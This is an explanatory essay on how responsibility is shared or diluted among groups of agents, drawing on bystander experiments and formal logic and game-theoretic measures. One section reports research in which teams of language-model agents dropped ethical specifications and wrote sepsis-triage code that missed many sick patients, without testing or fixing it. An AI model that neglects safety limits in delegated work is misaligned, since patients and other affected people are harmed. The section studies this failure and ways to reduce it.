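Conte and Paolucci hold the dilutionist view that each agent's share of responsibility shrinks as the number of agents with the same power grows. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) describes a related "dilution principle", which makes a member's moral responsibility proportional to their causal contribution to the group's harm or benefit. The two versions differ for bystanders, who may have contributed nothing to an attack but had the power to stop it.

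In *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility*, Mellema (1988) opposes the idea that sharing responsibility dilutes it. He tried to separate the factors that affect how responsible each group member is from those that people wrongly think affect it. Conte and Paolucci tentatively read him as holding that everyone who shares responsibility bears it. On the strongest form of that view, if ten people could each have prevented a harm, each is as responsible as one person would have been alone.

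Suppose a thief takes a suitcase worth €1,000 from a train while two passengers watch, and either could have stopped him by shouting. If the two divide the responsibility equally, each is responsible for €500. If ten passengers watch, each is responsible for €100. Without such dilution, each passenger is fully responsible for the loss in both cases.

Which view is more plausible depends on how the extra people affect each agent's power. The table compares the suitcase with two other harms. In one, every shopper buys one shirt, and each purchase causes €100 of harm. In the other, a river causes €1,000 of flood damage, and neighbours control equal stretches of the bank, so each can prevent only the damage from their own stretch.

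| Harm | Each of two agents could prevent | Each of ten agents could prevent | Equal share among two | Equal share among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen suitcase | €1,000 | €1,000 | €500 | €100 |
| Cheap shirts | €100 | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| Flood | €500 | €100 | €500 | €100 |

In the shirt and flood cases, an equal share is exactly what each agent could have prevented, so the two sides have little to disagree about. A neighbour with a tenth of the bank has less power than one with half of it, and so is less responsible. A shopper's share stays the same as more people shop, because each additional shopper adds more harm.

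The suitcase example is a hard case for the idea that responsibility is diluted when more people could act. A passenger can shout just as loudly with nine silent people beside her as with one. Conte and Paolucci define responsibility by the power to prevent a harm, and her power hasn't changed, so their definition gives no reason to reduce her responsibility.

They could reply that each passenger, like John's sister with the dog, may expect somebody else to act. But that excuse depends on what the passenger has reason to believe about the others, not directly on how many there are.

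Dilution is more convincing as a rule for dividing costs. If all ten passengers had to pay €1,000 each, the owner would receive €10,000 for a €1,000 suitcase. A sensible compromise is to hold each passenger fully to blame for doing nothing but let the owner collect only €1,000 in total. If nine of them disappear, the owner can fairly ask the tenth for the whole amount, because she could have prevented the whole loss. It would not be fair to ask a neighbour on the river for the whole amount, because he could have prevented only a tenth of the damage.

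*Who is responsible* presents the well-known objection that, if blame shrinks as participants are added, a murderer can reduce his own share by recruiting helpers. If a million people each dropped a grain of sand into a pit where his rival was trapped, nobody would be significantly to blame. The article calls denying that blame is diluted a radical solution, but it regards the logic of proportional shares as inexorable.

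Conte and Paolucci can answer part of this. The man who recruited the others could have called off the killing, so he had power over the whole harm, not just one grain. He is also guilty, and in their account guilt does not depend on how many people could have prevented the death. The helpers are a harder case, because if each could have withheld only one grain and the remaining sand would still have buried the victim, none of them had the power to save him. The definition therefore excuses them, as it excuses Sam for murdering a mayor who would have died anyway.

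### Do people act as if responsibility were diluted?

According to Conte and Paolucci, dilution is one reason bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when there are more of them. They cite the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who called the effect diffusion of responsibility.

In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, students sat in separate rooms and discussed college life through microphones and headphones. Each student then heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of the 26 who thought there was one other listener and 31% of the 13 who thought there were four others.

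Each student was clearly less likely to help when others could, but the decline was smaller than an equal division of responsibility would imply. If willingness to help were proportional to each person's share, the 85% rate for a lone listener would fall to about 43% with two listeners and 17% with five.

A victim cares less about whether a particular bystander helps than about whether anybody does. If each of n bystanders helps with probability q, independently of the others, then:

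chance that somebody helps = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With two bystanders at 62%, the chance is 86%. With five at 31%, it is 84%. The victim would be about as likely to get help from a group as from one person, because the larger number of possible helpers makes up for each one's reluctance. (The other listeners in the experiment were imaginary, so this is a calculation and not a result.)

Real groups are sometimes less likely to act than one person alone. Researchers staged 20 thefts in a single day on trains between two Polish cities, ten in front of one witness and ten in front of three. Lone witnesses told the victim in nine cases, but groups of three did so in only four. If each person in a group had independently been as likely to speak up as a lone witness, the victim would almost always have been told.

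Diffusion of responsibility is only one possible explanation for results like this. Bystanders may see that nobody else is reacting and conclude that nothing is wrong, or they may be afraid of looking foolish. In *Bystander reactions to a violent theft*, Schwartz and Gottlieb tried to separate these influences by exposing 72 male Israeli students to a violent crime during a sham discussion. They varied whether the student knew that the other bystanders were not reacting, and whether the others knew what he was doing. Another group of students witnessed the crime alone, which let the researchers measure the effect of other people's mere presence. They found that diffusion of responsibility reduced helping.

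Bystanders have been much less reluctant to help in other emergencies. Simply Psychology's *Piliavin (1969) Subway Samaritan Study* describes an experiment in which a person pretended to collapse on a New York subway train. Passengers helped an apparently ill victim in 62 of 65 trials, and larger crowds did not reduce helping. Unlike participants in the headphone experiment, the passengers could see the victim and one another, so they could tell whether someone was already helping.

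The amount of danger may matter too. In *The unresponsive bystander*, Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) noted that most earlier research had used emergencies without danger or violence, and proposed that the presence of others might not reduce helping in dangerous ones. In 2011, Peter Fischer and other colleagues combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect, but the reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies.

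Security cameras recorded 219 street disputes in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten of them, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

This is good news for victims, but it doesn't show that individuals are unaffected by the presence of others. If each of two bystanders independently has a 50% chance of intervening, and each of ten has only a 25% chance, the chance that somebody intervenes still rises from 75% to 94%. The recordings also can't show what the same people would have done alone, and some of them may have known the people fighting.

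Together, the experiments support a limited version of Conte and Paolucci's claim about behaviour. People often do less when they believe that others could act, but the effect varies with what they can see and how serious the situation is, so it can't be calculated simply by dividing by the number of people present.

### What a promise adds

If people hesitate because nobody in particular has the job, giving one of them the job should help. Thomas Moriarty tested this in the summer of 1972 by staging thefts at Jones Beach in New York. One member of his team left a portable radio on a blanket, and another took the radio. Some people sitting nearby had agreed to watch the victim's belongings, and others had not.

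Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, reports that people who had agreed to watch a stranger's belongings were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop the thief. ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009) reports that 20% of people intervened without a request and 95% with one. In a second experiment, at Automat cafeterias in New York City, the thief took a suitcase while its owner was away, and people who had agreed to watch it were again more likely to intervene.

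Agreeing to watch a radio doesn't change a person's strength or distance from it, so the two groups had much the same physical power to stop the thief. In Conte and Paolucci's terms, both could have primary responsibility, but only the people who had agreed also had a task. Part of the effect came from greater awareness, because someone watching a blanket is better placed to see a theft. But commitment still made a difference among people who saw the theft.

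The promise may not be the only reason bystanders intervened, because the conversation also made the victim someone they had met. ABC News repeated the beach theft with actors and hidden cameras, and one man chased the thief for more than 200 yards. ABC attributed this to the small community that a simple conversation had created. A stricter test would compare people who agreed to watch the radio with people who had an equally friendly conversation about something else.

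In a preliminary test for *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, Austin (1979) found that bystanders intervened only if they had made a verbal commitment. In Austin's staged thefts, the bystanders were students sitting alone in a corridor of a classroom building. If the preliminary test used the same setting, diffusion of responsibility can't explain why uncommitted bystanders did nothing, because they had nobody to share responsibility with. They may have been unsure whether they were seeing a theft or whether it was any of their business. Agreeing to watch someone's things settles the second question in advance. Moriarty similarly concludes that a prior commitment simplifies the decision for a bystander who is conflicted about what to do.

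These experiments don't determine who is responsible, because what most people do in a situation doesn't settle what they ought to answer for. The four in five people who let the thief go at Jones Beach could presumably have shouted at him, so a definition based on power would make them responsible even if nobody ever helped strangers. The experiments do support the owner's decision to rely on a neighbour who has agreed to watch the radio. With a 95% chance of help, the owner can reasonably stop worrying and go for a swim.

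### Teams of language-model agents

Groups of programs can fail in a similar way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents built on language models with teams of them on 12 tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but followed ethical specifications less well. The researchers attributed this partly to the division of work, because agents working on a narrow part of a problem dropped the ethical limits that applied to the whole.

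*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether diffusion of responsibility could explain such results. In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

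The agents could not meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, this would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

In one arrangement, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a separate coder agent. The coders could not message one another, and all nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model in each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus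 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This suggests that the behaviours explain most of the gap but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign them at random.

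Teams also did worse on a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap was 3 to 17 points depending on the model, but the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the average difference, and that result was not statistically significant.

Comparing one agent with nine can't isolate the effect of the number of agents, because the nine also had separate tasks. A coder that ignores a fault in another coder's part may be following its instructions, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge. But they also compared ways of assigning responsibility while keeping the team the same size. In one version, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any safety problem it saw. In another, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

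On the sepsis task, making everyone responsible did not close the gap. Appointing a safety lead raised the average score 26 points above the ordinary team's, although the effect was uneven for two of the models. Adding a written safety specification increased the improvement to 32 points and made it more reliable. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference, but the lead and the specification together added about 9 points.

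In both versions, the coders had the same editing tools and were allowed to repair other agents' work. The main difference was whether eight agents shared a general responsibility or one agent had it as a particular task. As on the beach, someone who could prevent a harm was more likely to act when it was somebody's job to do so.

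## Can logic and game theory compute who is responsible?

Conte and Paolucci planned in 2004 to turn their definitions into a logic, and in 2006 they proposed one with Paolo Turrini. In it, they again based responsibility on the power to prevent social damage and distinguished shared from collective responsibility. They objected that formal theories usually reduced responsibility to causation, and they wanted a theory that also applies before damage occurs.

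The 2006 work used a modified form of ATEL-R*, an alternating-time epistemic logic with recall. Logics of this kind can express what each agent knows and whether a group has a strategy that guarantees some result whatever everyone else does. The 2004 article's reading of "prevent p" as "p is never true" lacked this guarantee. The 2006 language also covered goals and past events.

The 2004 article had called for a numerical measure as well. Other researchers have since proposed several, and these disagree about quite simple cases.

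### Four leaders and a cup of wine

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines responsibility for groups first and then divides it among individuals. In its main example, the leaders of four communities, N, E, W and S, visit a king. N has a pill with 1 gram of poison, and E has one with 3 grams. W has a pill with 3 grams of an antidote, and S has one with 5 grams. One gram of antidote neutralises one gram of poison, but 4 grams of either substance are enough to kill. All four leaders know this.

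N and E have access to the king's wine first, and then W and S do. None of them knows what the others are doing. All four drop their pills into the cup. The 4 grams of poison neutralise 4 of the 8 grams of antidote, and the remaining 4 grams of antidote kill the king.

No leader could have saved him alone. If S had kept his pill, for example, W might have kept his too, leaving 4 grams of poison in the cup. Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore look for responsible groups. A group is responsible for a bad state if the state has occurred and, at some earlier moment, the group had a joint strategy to avoid it, given what its members knew. The strategy must work whatever everyone else does. The group must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it could have avoided the state.

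Four groups meet these conditions:

| Group | Strategy that saves the king | Most that can remain in the cup |
|---|---|---|
| WS | W drops his pill, S keeps his | 3 grams of antidote |
| NS | both keep their pills | 3 grams of poison or antidote |
| ES | both keep their pills | 3 grams of antidote |
| NEW | E drops his pill, N and W keep theirs | 3 grams of poison |

N and W are not a responsible group without E. If all three keep their pills, S can still kill the king with 5 grams of antidote, and N and W's other plans also leave a way for the king to die. N, W and S could have saved the king together, but W and S didn't need N, so the responsible group is W and S.

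The phrase "given what its members knew" means that the strategy must be uniform, so each agent does the same thing in all situations it cannot tell apart. W cannot plan to drop his antidote only if the cup contains poison, because he cannot see what is in it. The restriction makes no difference in this example, since the same four groups could have saved the king even if W and S could have seen how much poison was in the cup.

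Suppose a nurse has two unlabelled bottles, one of which contains an antidote, and has time to give a patient only one. "Give the antidote" is not a uniform strategy, but "give the left-hand bottle" is. She gives the right-hand bottle, the antidote was in the other, and the patient dies. Under the 2019 formal definition, she is responsible for not guessing correctly, because the definition requires only that a uniform strategy would have worked in her actual situation.

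*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) avoids this result because strategic responsibility requires a strategy that works in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The nurse had no such strategy, so she is not responsible. This requirement is closer to Conte and Paolucci's view that an agent must be able to foresee a harm.

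### From groups to individual shares

Each leader belongs to at least one responsible group, but S belongs to three of the four. Yazdanpanah and colleagues turn this into individual shares using the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint result according to what each participant adds.

If the leaders join a rescue party one at a time, at some point a new member makes the party capable of saving the king. A leader's share is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which he is that member.

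The four leaders can join in 24 different orders. If S joins second or third, he is decisive, because he can save the king with any one of the others and no two of them can do it without him. If he joins first, the next leader is decisive. If he joins last, the other three can already save the king. S is therefore decisive in half of the orders, and N, E and W are each decisive in one sixth.

The general formula is:

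share of a = sum over all groups G without a of [ |G|! × (n − |G| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(G with a) − v(G) ]

Here n is the number of agents, |G| is the size of group G, and v(G) is 1 if G contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. For S, each of the three one-agent groups and three two-agent groups contributes 1/12, for a total of 6/12. N, E and W each get 2/12.

N, with 1 gram of poison, gets exactly the same share of responsibility as E, with 3 grams, although Yazdanpanah and colleagues remark that leaders with more power get a larger share. The size of a pill affects this share only by determining which groups could have saved the king, and N and E are equally useful to those groups.

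Considering groups also helps with harms that no individual could have prevented. Suppose a traveller is about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons his water, a second empties the canteen, and he dies of thirst. Neither enemy alone could have prevented his death, because the other might still have acted. Together they could have, so each gets a 1/2 share of the responsibility.

The same reasoning applies to Sam, who is not responsible for murdering the mayor under Conte and Paolucci's definition because Jack's device made the death inevitable. If the history begins before Jack installed the device, Sam and Jack together could have saved the mayor, and Sam gets half the responsibility. This is better than none, although it is odd that Jack gets as much as Sam, who fired the gun. If a brain disease had made the death inevitable instead of the device, no group of agents could have prevented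 the murder, and Sam would again have no share.

### Counting causes instead of powers

A different kind of measure starts from what agents contributed to an outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of one event for another as

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If the event is not a cause of the outcome at all, its degree is 0.

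Suppose a candidate wins an election 11 to 0. No single vote decided the result, but if five voters had chosen his opponent, he would have won 6 to 5 and each remaining vote for him would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an actual 6 to 5 victory, k is 0 and each voter who chose the winner has a degree of 1, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains. The five who voted for the opponent have a degree of 0 because they did not cause the victory.

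A power-based measure gives different results. Any six of the eleven voters could have defeated the candidate by voting for his opponent. All the voters are in the same position, so each gets a Shapley share of 1/11, whatever the outcome of the vote.

| Measure | Each voter, 11 to 0 | Each winning voter, 6 to 5 | Each losing voter, 6 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal degree | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the power to prevent | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

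The causal measure counts contributors to the victory, and the power-based measure counts everyone who could have helped to prevent it. The last column is a problem for the power-based measure because it gives the losing voters as large a share as anyone else. They did everything they could to stop the candidate, and Conte and Paolucci would excuse them for that.

The share makes more sense before the vote. In *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yazdanpanah and Dastani describe a congress of five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens, who vote as parties. A bill needs six votes, so the Democrats can block it alone, and the Republicans and Greens can block it together. They give the Republicans a degree of 3/5 and the Greens 2/5, which is each party's proportion of the smallest blocking group it belongs to. They suggest that a campaign against the bill could use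 such numbers to decide where to spend its money. For that, the campaign needs to know who can stop the bill, which doesn't depend on how anyone later votes.

The two approaches also differ on when adding people dilutes responsibility. If ten passengers silently watch a thief take a suitcase, and a shout from any one of them would have stopped him, a causal model that treats silence as an event gives each passenger a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/10, because the shares must add up to 1. In the causal measure, adding people lowers the degree only if it makes each person's contribution less necessary.

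The size of a contribution can have little effect on the degree of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* considers a voter who controls 1,000 votes and may split them, and another who controls only one. If both support the winner, the smaller voter still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a single change by the larger voter could make the smaller voter's vote decisive.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, to account for what an agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, the degree of responsibility they should have expected before firing. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what an agent should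 have known than about what it did know. Conte and Paolucci treat the man who lends his car similarly.

Baier and colleagues object that the causal measure can depend too much on accidents. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0. Baier and colleagues would hold both equally responsible. They compare the children to two assassins who shoot at the same person without knowing of each other, and think both should answer for the death, whichever bullet arrives first. In Conte and Paolucci's terms, a causal measure is more useful for establishing guilt than responsibility.

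### When no individual is responsible

In many formal models, an individual agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have guaranteed that the outcome would not happen. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an example of two factories to show how this strict test can leave nobody responsible.

Two factories, A and B, can dump a pollutant into a river, and 15 kg will kill the fish. If A has 20 kg and B has 10 kg, and both dump, only A is responsible. A could have saved the fish by not dumping, whatever B did, but B could not. If each has 10 kg, both are responsible, since either could have kept the total below 15 kg.

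Now suppose each factory has 20 kg of pollutant and they decide at the same time. Neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other has enough pollutant to kill them. So if the fish die, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that neither factory is individually responsible even though the two together could have saved the fish.

The gap is smaller when the agents decide in turn. If A goes first and does not dump, and B knows this, B can guarantee that the fish live, so B is responsible if it dumps anyway. Jiang and Naumov compare this to traffic rules that settle who must give way at a junction, so that after an accident it is clear which driver should have waited.

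If A dumps, a responsibility gap remains, because B can no longer save the fish and A could never have guaranteed their survival. But A could have guaranteed that *somebody* would be responsible if they died, by not dumping and so leaving B able to save them. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible in the ordinary way, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

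A more familiar example comes from academic conferences. If a committee member does not review a paper assigned to her, she is responsible. If nobody is assigned the paper, the committee's chair has second-order responsibility for the missing review. This example is especially relevant to task-based responsibility because the chair's job includes making sure that somebody has the task.

With three factories, each holding 20 kg and deciding in turn, there can also be a second-order gap. If A dumps first, neither B nor C can save the fish, and no factory could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible in the ordinary way. A then has third-order responsibility, because holding back would have given B the power to close the gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, and some combination of their actions is acceptable, then after any unacceptable result at least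 one agent is responsible at order n or lower.

Higher-order responsibility helps find one individual to answer for an outcome. Suppose A holds back, B dumps, and then C dumps. B and C are responsible for the dead fish as a group, and they may blame each other. Only B has second-order responsibility, so B has to answer. But the method avoids spreading responsibility among several agents by clearing some of them completely. Here it clears C at every order because the fish were already doomed, even though C also dumped 20 kg of pollutant into the river.

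Checking for responsibility gaps is also computationally hard. To show that a procedure has no ordinary gap, a program has to establish that *for every* combination of actions that ends badly, *there is* an agent with an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome *for every* later choice by the others. This statement has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". Each further order of responsibility adds two more, so order d requires 2d + 1 layers. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is as hard as any problem of this form, or "Π₂d₊₁-complete". Trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical. Twenty factories with one yes-or-no decision each have about a million combinations of actions, and fifty have about a million billion.

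### Anticipating responsibility in a plan

An agent that could work out in advance what it might be responsible for could choose its plans accordingly. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, distinguish three ways an agent can be responsible for an outcome:

- *Active responsibility*: the agent's own actions guaranteed the outcome, which was not inevitable.
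- *Passive responsibility*: the agent could have prevented the outcome, given what all the others did.
- *Contributive responsibility*: the agent belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the group's actions would not have guaranteed it.

The third notion is needed for cases like three men pushing a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man guaranteed the fall or could have stopped it by himself, but each belonged to a pair whose pushing was sufficient.

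Under these definitions, whether a responsibility gap exists depends partly on the test used. The table applies several tests to two factories that each have 20 kg of pollutant and decide at the same time.

| Test | Only A dumps | Both dump |
|---|---|---|
| Could have guaranteed the fish's survival alone | nobody | nobody |
| Passive responsibility | A | nobody |
| Active responsibility | A | both |
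| Contributive responsibility | A | both |
| Causal degree | A 1, B 0 | 1/2 each |
| Share of the power to prevent | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

If only A dumps, it is strange to hold nobody responsible, and just as strange to give half the responsibility to B, which did nothing wrong. The passive, active, contributive and causal tests avoid both verdicts because they depend on what the factories actually did.

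An agent checks one of its plans against every combination of starting situation and other agents' plans that it thinks possible. It anticipates responsibility for an outcome if it would be responsible in at least one of these cases.

Suppose two robots each stand next to a table, and both want both tables lifted. They cannot communicate, and neither can lift the other's table. If one robot stays idle while the other lifts its own table, the idle robot will be passively responsible for the failure. Each robot can avoid this risk only by lifting its own table. If both reason this way, both tables are lifted, although neither robot could have guaranteed that.

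Parker and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a goal is possible, and every agent follows a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for failure, then the agents reach the goal. Checking whether a plan carries this risk is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the check is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning for a single agent.

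The result doesn't help when every plan carries some risk. If two people meet in a corridor, each can step left or right, and either choice may lead to a collision that the other choice would have avoided. They need a convention, or one has to go first.

Avoiding responsibility for one harm can also make an agent too cautious. In another of Parker and colleagues' examples, a self-driving vehicle approaches a junction and knows that a second vehicle is nearby, but not whether it has already crossed. If both drive on at the same time, they collide, and each is passively responsible because it could have waited. The first vehicle can rule out this responsibility only by waiting at every step, which makes it actively responsible for never getting across.

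Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, extend the approach to agents with several goals. A robot called Anna cleans a shopping centre, where a customer, Ben, can help or hinder her. What she achieves depends on both of them:

| Anna's plan | If Ben acts in one way | If Ben acts in the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | waters the plants and empties the bins | cleans the windows |
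| Plan 2 | achieves nothing | waters the plants and empties the bins |

Suppose Anna chooses plan 1 and Ben acts in the second way, so only the windows get cleaned. An accuser can point out that plan 2 would have taken care of the plants and the bins. But Anna has an excuse, because plan 2 would have achieved nothing if Ben had acted differently. Parker and colleagues call an agent liable only if the accuser can name an alternative that would have been at least as good whatever the others did.

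They also connect responsibility with regret, the difference between what an agent achieved and the best it could have achieved given what the others did. If all tasks count equally, plan 1 can leave Anna at most one task short of the best result, while plan 2 can leave her two short, so plan 1 minimises her greatest possible regret. Parker and colleagues show that a plan minimises both simple responsibility and responsibility without an excuse exactly when it minimises regret and no other plan beats it overall. Their agents can rank some goals above others, as Conte and Paolucci's do with harms, but the ranking has to come from outside the model.

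### Sharing responsibility when luck is involved

All these models are hard to apply when outcomes depend on chance, because an agent can then rarely guarantee a result. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the Shapley value to probabilities.

Two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. The first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. By not braking, the cars raised that chance from 0.12 to 1, so only the difference, 0.88, is due to their choices.

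To divide the 0.88, Mu and Najib hold some cars to what they actually did and assume that the rest act as safely as possible. If only the first car fails to brake, the chance of a crash is 0.6, because the second may slide into it. If only the second fails to brake, the chance is 0.2. Averaging over the two orders in which the cars can be added gives:

first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

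second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. This fits Conte and Paolucci's view that an agent with more aversive power has more responsibility.

Under this method, agents that used their power are also not held responsible. If the first car had braked and the second had not, the first would get 0 and the second 0.08. In the factory example, A is fully responsible if only A dumps, and the two factories share responsibility equally if both do. In the election won by 6 to 5, each winning voter would get 1/6 and each losing voter 0, while in an 11 to 0 victory every voter would get 1/11. This is a better measure than the 2019 shares for looking back at a harm, because it depends on both what agents could have done and what they did.

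Mu and Najib also study agents that weigh their expected responsibility against their reward, such as a car that is rewarded for arriving sooner but bears responsibility for any crash. They look for stable combinations of strategies, in which no agent would do better by changing only its own strategy. For goals such as reaching a place or avoiding a crash, a program can find these combinations using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, although it may take a very long time.

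### Assigning tasks before assigning responsibility

The models so far mostly concern primary responsibility. TasCore, a framework from 2020, deals with tasks. In their presentation of it, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, in *Multiagent Task Coordination as Task Allocation Plus Task Responsibility*, describe parents who want a family picnic with home-made food at a clean spot in the countryside. They divide the work among their children, Alex, Bob and Cathy, according to three principles:

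- *Suitability*: the children must be able to achieve the goal together. The parents can reasonably expect a modest picnic, but not a festival.
- *Validity*: the tasks must add up to the whole goal. If the parents assign the driving and the cleaning but forget the food, all the children may do their jobs and there will still be nothing to eat.
- *Justifiability*: responsibility must follow the tasks. If the parents gave the food to Alex, they cannot justifiably hold Bob responsible for it, even if he can cook.

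A TasCore task allocation divides the goal into parts and gives each part to a minimal group that has a uniform strategy to achieve it. If two groups share a member, the combined group must also be a minimal group that can achieve both parts. This keeps an agent from receiving two tasks it could do separately but not together.

A group is responsible for a task at a given moment if it received the task earlier and the task is still not done. In the example, Alex and Bob have the task of preparing the food, and Cathy has the task of driving. If the family arrives without food, the Shapley value gives Alex and Bob 1/2 each and Cathy nothing.

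TasCore gives tasks only to groups that can do them, so no agent accepts an impossible task as long as the model of the world is correct. For example, it would never send a courier to an island he cannot reach. But if an unexpected storm stops a courier who was able to deliver when he got the job, he is still responsible under the definition.

The shares also don't depend on who did the work. Suppose the meal takes two cooks, and Alex waits in the kitchen all morning while Bob is out. They still get 1/2 each, since the calculation depends only on which group had the task. A calculation like Mu and Najib's, applied within the group, would distinguish Alex from Bob.

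Conte and Paolucci disagree with the principle of justifiability. Suppose Bob could have prepared the food, but the task was Alex's. TasCore gives Bob no responsibility for the hungry family, while Conte and Paolucci would say that his responsibility is only reduced, as with the sister who did not get the job of walking the dog.

TasCore's verdict helps someone decide whose work to criticise or penalise, and it lets Bob leave the cooking to Alex. Conte and Paolucci's verdict matters when an assignment fails. If Alex burns his hand an hour before the family leaves and only Bob knows, the parents will want Bob to cook or at least to tell them. If he does neither, they can fairly ask why.

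TasCore can respond to such events because it lets the parents reassign tasks whenever the situation changes. But it does not make Bob responsible for telling the parents that they need to reassign them.

### Tasks that nobody accepted

To use any of these models, someone has to write down what every agent could do and, for most of the models, what each agent knew. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume in their 2019 model that the judge knows all of this and everything that happened. They suggest that a judge who knows less could cautiously hold a group responsible only if it would be responsible in every history that fits the evidence. John would need such a judge for Mary and Ron, who each say that the other had agreed to take care of the fax.

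The models also leave out most of what excuses people. Chockler and Halpern deliberately ignore intentions, and Parker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their notions are not enough for moral responsibility. For example, a witness whose truthful testimony leads to an execution had the power to prevent it, but a measure of power alone does not distinguish her from someone who caused a death by lying.

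The most important omission for task-based responsibility is acceptance. In TasCore, parents assign the tasks, and the definitions don't require the children to agree to them or even hear about them. Tom's manager appointed him fire warden by emailing an old address, yet Tom would be responsible as soon as he had the task and the floor went unchecked. The framework assumes that members of an organisation ought to do their tasks and will prefer to do them if they can. It also doesn't represent an entrusting agent who counts on someone and stops looking for alternatives, so it can establish that Alex failed at his task but not whom he has to answer to.

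Yazdanpanah and colleagues left task and role responsibility to future work in 2019. TasCore later did the same with delegation and commitments, and suggested adding communicative actions to the physical ones. A promise could then change what the agents know, and a model could record it as a public commitment of the kind Singh describes.

TasCore guarantees a valid allocation for every suitable goal because it only has to find groups that are able to do the tasks. Requiring agents to accept their tasks would change the definition of responsibility and could also break this guarantee. If the children could refuse, the family might be able to have a picnic but have nobody who agrees to cook.

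## How do multi-agent organisations assign tasks and trace responsibility for them?

A publisher that needs a medical handbook translated can hire four translators itself, or it can hire an agency that passes the job to a smaller agency, which then hires the translators. If a wrong dose appears in the translation, the publisher will want to know whose mistake it was, and will find out more easily if it hired the translators itself.

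Conte and Paolucci compare these two kinds of organisation in their 2004 article. In a flat organisation, the agents doing the work are all on the same level, so the more of them there are, the more may have to answer for a mistake, and their responsibility may be diluted. But once the publisher has found the translator who made the mistake, the two can settle the matter directly.

In a layered organisation, agents pass tasks down to others but remain fully responsible for them. For example, a translation agency that passes work to others still owes the publisher the whole translation. But the publisher can't easily see who did the work, or negotiate with them. Conte and Paolucci call this hidden responsibility, and think it is most likely when one group with a collective task contains another. Outsourcing has the same effect as delegation within a firm.

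A flat organisation can avoid diluting responsibility by giving its members separate tasks. If four translators each work on different chapters of a book, whoever translated page 90 is responsible for a mistake on it. Having all four share a task, such as checking the whole book for consistency, risks diluting responsibility.

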